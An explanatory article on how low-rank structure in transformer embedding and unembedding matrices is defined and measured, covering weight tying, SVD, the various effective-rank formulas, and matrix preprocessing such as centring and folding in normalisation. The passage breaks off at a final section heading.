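# Low-rank structure in transformer embedding matrices: how it is measured, how it depends on model width, and what it reveals

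## The embedding matrices and what it means for them to be low-rank

A transformer language model computes with vectors, but its input and output are text split into discrete units called tokens. Two matrices convert between tokens and vectors. The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token the model can read. The unembedding matrix, also called the LM head or output layer, turns the last vector the model computes into one score per token, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token. Both matrices are tall and narrow, and researchers often call them "low-rank", which roughly means that they contain fewer independent directions than their size suggests. The term can refer to three different claims, one that is true of every such matrix because of its shape, one that requires a measurement, and one that requires an experiment.

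### From a token to a prediction

Tokens are mostly words and pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges frequent adjacent pairs into longer tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues found that this wasted vocabulary slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between letters and punctuation. The resulting vocabulary size, V, is 50,257 tokens. The model width, d, is the number of coordinates in the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and it is 768 in the smallest GPT-2.

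Suppose the text so far ends in the token "Barack". The model looks up that token's row in the embedding matrix, which has V rows and d columns, and gets a vector of d = 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Each layer then takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream". Its value at a given position and layer is a hidden state, h.

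After the last layer GPT-2 normalises h and takes its dot product with each of the V rows of the unembedding matrix. The results are the logits, z₁ to z_V, one per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V))

Only differences between logits count here. Add 5 to every logit and the factor exp(5) cancels from top and bottom.

Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which has only the embedding and unembedding matrices. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token. In their example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". For GPT-2's vocabulary, the full table of token pairs has about 2.5 billion entries, and the model must approximate it with the product of two matrices that have 38.6 million entries each. Every deeper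 transformer also contains this product, as the path by which a token's embedding goes directly to the output without passing through any layer.

### One matrix or two

Many models use a single matrix for both jobs. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended this practice, called weight tying, after finding that it improved the predictions of several language models of the time. It also saves parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices make up more than 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a small research model that keeps them separate. At 2.8 billion parameters the share is about 9%, so the saving matters less, and most models with many billions of parameters now keep the matrices separate.

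When the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, a zero-layer transformer scores token B after token A by the dot product of their two rows, which is also the score of A after B. It therefore gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". In a deeper model, the layers between the two matrices have to supply the asymmetry.

Press and Wolf observed that a tied matrix evolves more like an output matrix than an input one. Lopardo and colleagues checked this in transformers by rotating each matrix of an untied model to match a tied model's matrix as closely as possible, then comparing the vectors token by token using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). For the two versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model, similarity to the tied matrix was 0.669 for the untied output matrix and 0.420 for the untied input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B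 (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.507 for output and 0.376 for input. Neither pair isolates the effect of tying; the two OLMo runs, for example, used different versions of their training data. But Lopardo and colleagues also found a cause, which is that gradients from the output side are much larger early in training. Scaling up the input side's gradients weakened the tied matrix's bias toward the output role.

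Rotating a matrix does not change its singular values, so this comparison is directly relevant to studying rank. The spectrum of a tied matrix is probably closer to that of an output matrix than an input matrix, so comparing it with the spectrum of an untied model's input matrix treats two different kinds of matrix as the same.

### How large the matrices are

| Model | Vocabulary size V | Width d | V divided by d | Tied? |
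|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 65 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 99 | yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 111 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 | no |

The GPT-2 sizes come from Radford and colleagues, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists weight tying as the default for that model. The sizes of the other three models come from *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), a single-author preprint that decomposes their output matrices.

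The developers' own documents do not all agree with these values of V. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives 256,128, and its count of 590,118,912 embedding parameters is exactly 256,128 × 2,304. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) counts 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens, which leaves 271 rows of the matrix without a token. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) attributes the surplus rows in the previous generation to distributed training. The width of 1,536 also appears in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), whose models take their architecture directly from Qwen2.5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does not mention tying, but it counts 1.16 billion embedding and unembedding parameters in total. That is 2 × 201,088 × 2,880, so there must be two matrices.

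A few hundred rows do not change the picture. In all four models V is between 65 and 111 times d.

### Rank and singular values by hand

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (Counting columns gives the same number.) Here is an unembedding matrix for a toy model with V = 4 and d = 2:

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
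|---|---|---|
| hot | 7 | 1 |
| warm | 5 | 3 |
| cool | 3 | 5 |
| cold | 1 | 7 |

The matrix has four rows but its rank is 2, because the rows for "warm" and "cool" are mixtures of the rows for "hot" and "cold". "Warm" is two thirds "hot" plus one third "cold", and "cool" is one third "hot" plus two thirds "cold".

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

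W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the d-dimensional space of hidden states, and each u is a list of V scores, one per token. The singular value s is the strength of that piece. The v's all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the u's. The spectrum is the list of singular values in decreasing order, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

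For the toy matrix, the two directions are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The two coordinates of every row add up to 8, so the dot product with v₁ gives all four tokens a score of 8/√2. The scores with v₂ are 6/√2, 2/√2, −2/√2 and −6/√2. These two lists of scores are perpendicular, which confirms the choice of directions, and their lengths are the singular values: s₁ = √128 ≈ 11.3 and s₂ = √40 ≈ 6.3. The squares of the singular values, 128 and 40, add up to 168, which is also the sum of the squared entries of the matrix.

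Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that keeping a matrix's k largest singular values and dropping the rest gives the best approximation of rank k, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original entries. This error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. With k = 1, the toy matrix becomes four identical rows, (4, 4). The entries in each column are off by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the squared error across both columns is 40, which equals s₂².

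This best approximation is useless as a language model, though. For the hidden state h = (0.5, 0), the original matrix gives logits of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The approximation gives every token a logit of 2 and so a probability of 25%, and the probabilities would be equal for any other hidden state too. It keeps 76% of the sum of squares, but the strong direction it keeps adds the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels. All of the toy model's information about temperature is in the weak direction, which the approximation drops. The approximation is best in the sense of the Eckart-Young theorem, which means that it minimises errors in the entries of the matrix, but a language model is trained to minimise errors in its predictions.

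### Reading the weights without running the model

The second list of scores, u₂, sorts the four tokens from hot to cold, and we can compute it without running the model on any text. This appeals to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network has learned from its internals. The weights are the same for every input, but most interpretability methods study the vectors a model produces from particular inputs, so their findings depend on those inputs.

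Most weights are hard to interpret because their rows and columns have no labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This sets aside layer normalisation, whose learned gains complicate the argument slightly. A single coordinate of a hidden state therefore need not mean anything by itself. However, each row of the embedding and unembedding matrices belongs to a known token. An SVD of either matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score along each direction in the hidden space, so a person can inspect a direction by printing its twenty highest-scoring tokens. Miyashita does this in five lines of code. For one direction of GPT-OSS-120B, the tokens near the top include INTERNAL, VALID, RESULT and REQUIRED.

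Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended these labels to the rest of the network. Working mostly with GPT-2 medium, they multiplied the attention and feed-forward weights by the embedding matrix to express them as scores over the vocabulary. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge film reviews and projected the weight changes this way, they got words that express opinions of films.

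Dar and colleagues note that the embedding matrix must have full rank, d, to translate hidden states into vocabulary scores and back without loss. If its rank were lower, some changes to a hidden state would leave every score the same, and no one could detect them from the scores. Full rank was not enough to make the results legible, though. Dar and colleagues look only at the highest-scoring tokens, and for that purpose the transpose worked better than the exact inverse.

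### Three claims behind one word

**Rank at most d.** A matrix with 768 columns cannot have a rank above 768, however many rows it has. For GPT-2 small, that is about 1.5% of V, and in this sense every matrix in the table of models is very low-rank. But this limit follows from the matrix's shape, and a random matrix of the same shape also has rank 768 with probability one, so we can't use the rank to learn what training did.

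A table of a model's logits for many contexts, with one row per context, also has rank at most d. This restricts the set of next-token distributions the model can express (the "softmax bottleneck"). Gemma 2 is a partial exception because it passes each final logit z through 30·tanh(z/30). The rank limit holds for the logits before that step, but not necessarily after it.

A matrix can have d nonzero singular values and still be close to a matrix of much lower rank, if a few of the values are large and the rest are small. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be measured. Elhage and colleagues did so and reported, in a side remark without figures, that the spectra of both matrices decayed quickly in wide models, with the vectors concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions.

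The largest singular values alone don't show whether an embedding matrix is low-rank. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita finds a largest singular value of 135.4, a next one of 22.9 and a twentieth of 14.3. Another 1,516 follow, and if each of them were 10, the first twenty would hold less than a sixth of the sum of squares. Different measures count these small values differently, so they can disagree about how many directions the matrix effectively has.

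**A task that uses only some directions.** This claim is about what the model does with the matrix. The SVD splits the logits into the same pieces as the matrix:

logits = s₁(v₁·h)u₁ + s₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

The singular value is only one factor in each term. A direction with a large s contributes little if hidden states rarely point along its v, and it contributes nothing to the prediction if its u is the same for every token, as in the toy model. A direction with a small s may separate two otherwise similar words. On the input side, the singular value is an even less reliable guide to a direction's importance, because later layers can amplify a direction with a small s or ignore one with a large s.

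Elhage and colleagues concluded from their spectra that most dimensions of the residual stream are left free for other layers to store information in. This is plausible, but testing it requires the model's hidden states, because the spectrum of a weight matrix does not show which dimensions the other layers use. To find out which directions a task needs, one has to remove some from a trained model, or train a model without them, and measure how much worse the model predicts.

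## Measures of effective rank

A matrix's effective rank depends on how much weight the measure gives to small singular values. Researchers use at least half a dozen formulas, most of which give the same number when the nonzero singular values are all equal. When one value is much larger than the rest, the results can differ by a factor of more than forty.

A matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1, has rank 100. No trained matrix has a spectrum this simple, but the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Miyashita decomposed, also has one large singular value followed by a long tail.

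### Counting with a cut-off

The exact rank is fragile on a computer, because rounding turns zeros into tiny nonzero numbers. Software therefore computes a numerical rank, which is the number of singular values above a tolerance τ:

numerical rank = number of singular values with sᵢ > τ

In the example, the numerical rank is 100 for any tolerance below 1, and 1 for any tolerance between 1 and 10. By default, NumPy and PyTorch set the tolerance τ to the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times the machine precision. For a single-precision matrix with 151,936 rows, τ is 1.8% of the largest singular value. The largest singular value of Qwen2.5-1.5B's embedding matrix is 135.4, so any singular value below about 2.5 would count as zero. A full-rank matrix could therefore be reported as rank-deficient just because its largest singular value is very large.

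Random matrix theory offers a more principled tolerance. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, list seven soft counts and apply them to real networks such as the wiring of a fly's brain. One sets the cut-off at a multiple of the median singular value, assuming that most of the spectrum is noise. For a square matrix the multiple is about 2.86, which gives a count of 1 in the example. This count is correct if the 99 small values are noise, but far too low if they are what the model learned.

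Another common rule keeps the strongest directions until they hold a set share θ of the sum of squared singular values:

r(θ) = smallest r such that s₁² + … + sᵣ² ≥ θ × (sum of all sᵢ²)

The squares in the example add up to 100 + 99 = 199, and 90% of that is 179.1. The strong direction contributes 100, and reaching 179.1 takes another 80 directions, so the count is 81. The count depends heavily on θ. It is 1 at θ = 50% and 99 at θ = 99%. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses this measure but concedes that any choice of threshold is arbitrary. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, makes the same criticism of 80% and 90% thresholds.

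The 90% count has the advantage of an exact meaning. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best rank-81 approximation of this matrix loses less than 10% of its sum of squares, and no rank-80 approximation does as well. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) report the square root of the lost share, which they call "W-error", so a 10% loss is a W-error of 0.32.

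### Stable rank and participation ratio

The stable rank needs no threshold:

stable rank = (sum of all sᵢ²) / s₁²

In the example, the stable rank is 199/100, or 1.99. It is called stable because small perturbations barely change it, whereas adding a little noise to a matrix of rank 1 can raise its rank to 100. The stable rank depends only on the largest singular value and the sum of the squared singular values, not on how the rest of that sum is divided. Replacing the 99 ones with eleven 3s, whose squares also add up to 99, leaves the stable rank at 1.99.

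The participation ratio depends on the whole spectrum, though mostly on its top:

participation ratio = (sum of all sᵢ²)² / (sum of all sᵢ⁴)

In this example, the participation ratio is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9. If two directions are drawn independently, each with probability proportional to its squared singular value, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the chance that both draws give the same direction. The strong direction is drawn about half the time, so both draws give it about a quarter of the time. The participation ratio therefore can't be much above 4, however many weak directions share the other half of the probability.

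### Effective rank

In 2007, Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure for signal processing, where engineers often adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. The rank itself is an integer, so gradient descent cannot reduce it step by step. Roy and Vetterli wanted a version that varies continuously. Their formula first turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1, then takes the entropy of the shares, then the exponential of the entropy:

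pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(H)

Entropy, computed here with the natural logarithm, measures how evenly the shares are spread. For k equal shares it is log k, so its exponential is k. The effective rank is therefore the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy.

In the example, the singular values sum to 109. The strong direction has a share of 10/109, about 9.2%, and each of the others has 1/109. The entropy is 4.48 and the effective rank is 88.2. The effective rank stays close to 100, even though one direction is ten times as strong as any other, because 91% of the total is spread evenly over the other 99 directions.

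Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of a matrix lies between 1 and its rank, and that it equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant, transposing it or rotating it does not change its effective rank.

A variant uses the squared singular values as shares:

qᵢ = sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Squaring the singular values turns the 10 into 100 and leaves the 99 ones unchanged. The strong direction then holds just over half of the total, and the exponential of the entropy drops from 88.2 to 19.7. The value 19.7 is therefore also the ordinary effective rank of a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 99 of 1.

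Both versions come from the same paper. Many researchers start from a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are the variances of the data along its main directions. For centred data, these eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the data matrix's singular values. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024), for instance, describes Roy and Vetterli's measure as the entropy of normalised eigenvalues, and Del Giudice lists it as a measure on the eigenvalues of a covariance or correlation matrix. The formula is used correctly on that matrix, but in the example it gives 88 when applied to W and 20 when applied to WᵀW, which is smaller and easier to decompose.

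A theorem that L. L. Campbell published in 1960 gives a reason to prefer 20 when the rows of W are treated as data. Roy and Vetterli use it to justify the term "effective dimension". R independent random vectors with M coordinates each give M^R products of one coordinate from each vector. For large R, about exp(H)^R coefficients are enough to represent all these products with vanishing error, so each vector needs exp(H) coefficients on average. In Roy and Vetterli's version, the random vectors have a variance of sᵢ along direction i, but for the token vectors in an embedding matrix, the mean square along direction i is sᵢ²/V. Campbell's theorem therefore supports the squared variant as a count of the dimensions that the token vectors occupy, though 88 can still describe how even the spectrum is.

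### Why the numbers differ

Apart from the cut-off counts, all of these measures belong to one family. The Rényi entropy generalises the ordinary entropy with an adjustable order q:

H_q = log(p₁^q + p₂^q + …) / (1 − q)

Its exponential is again a count of directions. At order 0 every nonzero share counts equally, which gives the rank. As q approaches 1 the formula approaches the ordinary entropy. Higher orders give more weight to large shares, and in the limit of infinite q only the largest share matters. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, a preliminary report on controlling the spectra of weight matrices during training, identifies the participation ratio with order 2 and the stable rank with infinite order, both on squared shares. Using plain shares instead gives a second row of counts for the example:

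| Shares computed from | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular values | 100 (rank) | 88.2 (effective rank) | 59.7 | 10.9 (nuclear rank) |
| squared singular values | 100 (rank) | 19.7 (effective rank on squares) | 3.9 (participation ratio) | 2.0 (stable rank) |

The nuclear rank, which Thibeault and colleagues include in their list, is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one.

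All the differences in the table come from whether the singular values are squared and how heavily the large shares are weighted. The strong direction accounts for 9% of the sum of the singular values, 50% of the sum of their squares and 99% of the sum of their fourth powers. For any spectrum, moving down or to the right in the table either lowers the count or leaves it unchanged. *BenchScope* (2026) uses this ordering to argue that the participation ratio is the cautious choice when the danger is overstating the number of dimensions.

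The measures disagree in the example only because of one direction. Without it, every entry in the table would be 99. This matters for token vectors because their strongest direction is often close to their mean, which some researchers subtract before measuring.

Real data show similar gaps. Del Giudice computed three of these measures for 30 personality scores from 617,180 people in the United States. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix gave 17.5 dimensions at order 1, 10.8 at order 2 and 4.4 at infinite order.

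In language models, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style models with feed-forward layers of different widths and measured the covariance of those layers' activations. They call the exponential of the entropy "soft rank" and the participation ratio "hard rank". In their 70-million-parameter model, widening the layers from 512 to 4,096 raised the soft rank from 112 to 975, roughly in proportion to the width, but raised the hard rank only from 11 to 46. The soft rank alone would suggest that the model uses almost all of the extra width, and the hard rank alone that much of it is wasted. Jha and Reagen interpret these results to mean that widening mostly adds directions with little variance. The hard-rank trend is a poor fit in that model, where width explains only about a quarter of the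 variation in hard rank, but the hard rank was many times smaller than the soft rank at every width.

### Singular entropy and normalised effective rank

Godey and colleagues measure the spectra of output matrices with what they call "singular entropy". It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the normalised singular values and a uniform distribution, or in other words a measure of how far the spectrum is from flat. With the divergence in its usual order, a short calculation connects it to the effective rank:

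singular entropy = p₁ log(d·p₁) + p₂ log(d·p₂) + … = log d − H = log(d / effective rank)

In the example, with d = 100, the singular entropy is log(100/88.2), or about 0.125. A flat spectrum gives 0. The name is confusing because the singular entropy goes up when the entropy H goes down. In their list of contributions, Godey and colleagues describe the collapse of small models' spectra as an "explosion of the entropy", but it is the divergence that increases, while H decreases.

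Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, divide Roy and Vetterli's effective rank by its maximum, which is d for any output matrix with more rows than columns. The example scores 0.88. They quote some values in the text as percentages, so an "effective rank" of 80 there means 80% of the model width, not 80 directions.

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether low-rank output matrices harm small models, but not because they use different measures. Apart from a tiny constant that Kulkarni and colleagues add to each share, the normalised effective rank equals exp(−singular entropy), so either number can be converted exactly into the other.

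### One name, several formulas

Such conversions are possible only because both papers state their formulas. Elsewhere the name alone is a poor guide. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives the name "effective rank" to the participation ratio and rewrites it in a helpful form, as the rank divided by a penalty for unevenness:

participation ratio = r / (1 + variance / mean²)

where r is the rank and the mean and variance are those of the nonzero squared singular values. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* calls the threshold count "energy-based effective rank". Thibeault and colleagues call all seven of their measures effective ranks. Some mathematicians also call the stable rank "numerical rank", which is easy to confuse with the count above a tolerance.

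An effective rank of 4, 20, 81 or 88 could therefore be correct for the example matrix. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same formula and prepared their matrices in the same way. If the models have different widths, it also matters whether effective rank is reported as a count or as a fraction of d.

Which measure to use depends on the question. A threshold count, reported with its threshold, suits compressing a matrix by truncating its SVD when errors in the entries matter. The stable rank is enough to show whether one direction dominates. It takes little computation because it needs only the sum of the squared entries and the largest singular value, which, as Li notes, a few steps of an iterative method can find without a full SVD. The participation ratio suits questions about how many strong directions there are. It needs no SVD either, because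 the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW.

The stable rank cannot replace the effective rank for questions about the whole spectrum, because it is insensitive to the tail. In Qwen2.5-1.5B's output matrix, the twenty largest singular values alone limit the stable rank to at most about 18, while the effective rank could be anywhere from a few dozen to about 1,500, depending on how quickly the tail falls off. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) cites this insensitivity as the reason for using the effective rank. It also found that the effective rank was a good point at which to truncate the weight matrices between the embedding and the output head of its models.

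For embedding matrices, the effective rank is a reasonable default, because a measure that gives the tail almost no weight would barely reflect changes in the weak directions. However, noise spread evenly over many directions raises the effective rank just as learned structure would, and none of these formulas can be used to distinguish the two.

Sampling is less of a problem for weight matrices than for hidden states. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that all existing measures of global dimensionality depend on the number of rows and columns in the sample. An embedding matrix is not a sample, since it contains the vector of every token in the vocabulary. But hidden states are computed from a sample of text, so two papers that used different amounts of text may report different values for the same model.

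### Intrinsic dimension

The measures so far describe flat subspaces, but points can also lie on a curved surface. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that contains them. For example, a winding mountain road extends in three dimensions, but the distance along the road is enough to locate a car on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one.

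Some estimators of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours within that radius. On a surface the number roughly quadruples, and in D dimensions it grows by a factor of about 2^D. These estimators measure this growth at short range, or a related quantity such as the ratio of the distances to the second-nearest and nearest neighbours, and solve for D.

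A low intrinsic dimension is compatible with full rank. Consider points with the 100 coordinates

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

for a few thousand evenly spaced values of t between 0 and 2π. They lie on a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. Yet the 100 columns of this data matrix are perpendicular to one another and have the same length, so all 100 singular values are equal. The rank, the effective rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank are all 100.

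The reverse also happens. If a cloud of random points fills 100 dimensions but is ten times as wide in one direction as in the others, its intrinsic dimension is 100 and its stable rank is about 2. Del Giudice stresses that effective dimensionality is not an approximation of intrinsic dimension, and that either can be larger. So an intrinsic dimension far below d is not evidence that an SVD could compress the matrix, because an SVD can only drop directions in which the points have little spread.

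### Average cosine similarity and isotropy

Papers on embedding geometry often report two more numbers next to the effective rank. Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, and the usual measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different vectors:

A(W) = average of (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖) over all i ≠ j

Godey and colleagues compute it for hidden states, and Kulkarni and colleagues for the rows of the output matrix. A value near 1 means that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

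Average cosine similarity measures how far the embedding vectors lean in a common direction. For a large vocabulary, it is almost exactly the squared length of the mean of the rows after each row is scaled to length 1. It is not a measure of rank, because it depends almost entirely on that mean and carries no information about how many other directions the vectors use.

The toy matrix with rows for "hot", "warm", "cool" and "cold" shows that a matrix can become less anisotropic while its rank falls. Its rank is 2 and its average cosine similarity is 0.71. Subtracting the mean row, (4, 4), changes the rows to (3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, 3). The average cosine similarity falls to −0.33, the lowest value possible for four vectors, so by this measure the matrix is no longer anisotropic. But the rank drops to 1, because all four rows now lie on a single line through the origin.

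The spectrum also does not determine the average cosine similarity. In the 100-value example, suppose all rows have the same length. If every token has the same score on the strong direction, the average cosine similarity is about 0.5. With the same singular values, it is about 0 if half the tokens have positive scores on that direction and half have negative scores, and the tail also averages to zero.

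The other number is partition-function isotropy. For a direction c of length 1, define

Z(c) = exp(c · w₁) + exp(c · w₂) + … + exp(c · w_V)

Z(c) is the denominator of the softmax for a hidden state equal to c. The isotropy is the smallest Z(c) divided by the largest, taken over the eigenvectors c of WᵀW, which are the directions v₁, v₂, … from the SVD. A value of 1 means the denominator is the same in each of these directions.

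Unlike rank, isotropy depends on the scale of the matrix. The toy matrix has an isotropy of 0.06. Dividing all its entries by 100 raises the isotropy to 0.95, because every exponential is then close to 1, while the rank and all the soft counts stay the same. Isotropy can also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign, since an SVD may return either v₁ or −v₁. For the toy matrix, flipping the sign of v₁ reduces the isotropy to 0.0002.

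## Preparing the matrix and choosing a baseline

The same formula for effective rank can give different results for the same model, depending on how the matrix is prepared. Part of the unembedding matrix has no effect on the model's predictions, and leaving it in can change the stable rank by a factor of more than a hundred. Even with a well-prepared matrix, the result needs a baseline, since a matrix of random numbers has an effective rank close to the maximum.

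### The mean row

Adding the same vector c to every row of an unembedding matrix W adds c·h to every logit, where h is the hidden state, and the softmax cancels this shift. Infinitely many matrices with different spectra therefore give exactly the same predictions.

The usual choice, called centring, is to subtract μ, the mean of all V rows, from each row. This leaves a smaller sum of squared entries than subtracting any other vector. The mean logit is always μ·h (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*), so centring makes the logits average zero in every context.

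A matrix whose rows all equal μ has a single nonzero singular value, √V·‖μ‖. In the toy matrix for "hot", "warm", "cool" and "cold", μ is (4, 4), which has length 5.66, and the largest singular value is √4 × 5.66 = 11.3. With a real vocabulary, √V is in the hundreds, so even a short mean row can dominate the spectrum. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a mean row of length 0.35 would be enough to produce the largest singular value of 135.4. The spectrum can't show whether the mean row does produce it, but if so, every token must have nearly the same score in u₁.

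Adding a constant to every entry of a matrix can greatly change some measures of its rank. For example, a matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 can be given the dimensions of GPT-2 small's embedding matrix, 50,257 by 768. Adding 0.5 to every entry raises the largest singular value from about 252 to 3,115 and barely changes the others. The stable rank falls from 608 to 5 and the participation ratio from 756 to 24, while the effective rank only falls from 766.5 to 744. If the matrix were used as an unembedding matrix, the model's predictions would be the same with or without the added constant.

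Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, and at the higher rates the mean row of the ordinary models moved far from zero. They attribute the shift to Adam, the standard optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. The learning rate can therefore change the rank of an uncentred matrix by shifting its mean row, which has no effect on predictions. Kulkarni and colleagues give a formula for effective rank that applies to W itself, with no centring step.

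The mean row matters when something other than an exact softmax depends on the logits. Some developers add a z-loss to the training objective, which penalises the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator and so changes when all logits rise by the same amount. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that centring changes this penalty but not the ordinary loss. Gemma 2 passes its logits through a tanh before the softmax, so subtracting the mean row from its matrix would change its predictions. The mean row also matters when logits are rounded. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 14.2%, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers this to 9.1%. The same difference of 0.5 would survive rounding if the logits were near zero.

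### Input and tied matrices

The embedding matrix has no such invariance. Adding c to each of its rows adds c to the hidden state that the first layer receives, and every later layer depends on that state. GPT-2 is an exception because it also adds a learned position vector to the token embedding, so subtracting c from every position vector would cancel the change. Pythia and Llama have no learned position vectors.

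Subtracting the mean row from an input embedding matrix is a valid way to describe how its rows spread around their average, but the result describes the centered matrix rather than the one the model uses.

For a tied matrix, the centred spectrum describes the output role and the uncentred spectrum describes what the first layer receives. Stollenwerk and colleagues also centred tied matrices after every training step, with similar gains in stability, but the other layers could adapt during training. Because the layers of a finished model can't adapt, anyone analysing the output role should centre a copy and leave the model's own matrix unchanged.

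### Folding in the final normalisation

A transformer normalises its hidden state just before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies coordinate j by a learned scale γⱼ and adds a learned shift βⱼ. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen use, omits the mean subtraction and the shift, and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation.

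In an untied model, the scale of each column of W is arbitrary because γ and β can offset it. Multiplying column j of W by ten and dividing γⱼ and βⱼ by ten changes the singular values of W but leaves every logit the same. Folding γ into the matrix removes this ambiguity, so the matrix to analyse is W·diag(γ), whose column j is γⱼ times column j of W. The shift β adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) derives how to move it into a separate bias. The division by the standard deviation cannot be folded in because the divisor depends on the input. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that it is only "one scalar per position", so it rescales all the singular values by the same factor and does not change the effective rank.

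LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of each hidden state's coordinates before multiplying by γ, so the hidden states that reach the folded matrix have no component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, drops that direction, folds in γ and subtracts the mean row. For Pythia-1B, whose width is 2,048, this leaves a matrix of 50,304 by 2,047.

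These steps can change a conclusion. Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state along the weakest 5% of directions with its average over other texts, then compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. In all ten models, changing the weak directions altered the predictions several times as much as the random changes did. When Xu took the directions from the raw matrix instead, the result reversed in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, where the effect was 0.71 times that of random changes. With γ folded in but no centring, changing the weak directions had the larger effect in every model, which suggests that folding was the step that mattered.

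Folding can also create very small singular values. In Qwen3-8B, γ is close to zero on a few coordinates, and two singular values are less than 5% of the typical value among the weakest directions. Qwen3-1.7B has three such values.

Centring and folding are routine in interpretability work. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) lists them among its standard preprocessing steps, and according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the TransformerLens library centres the unembedding matrix by default. So a spectrum computed from a model loaded in TransformerLens may differ from one computed from the released weights.

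### Unused rows, row lengths and rounding

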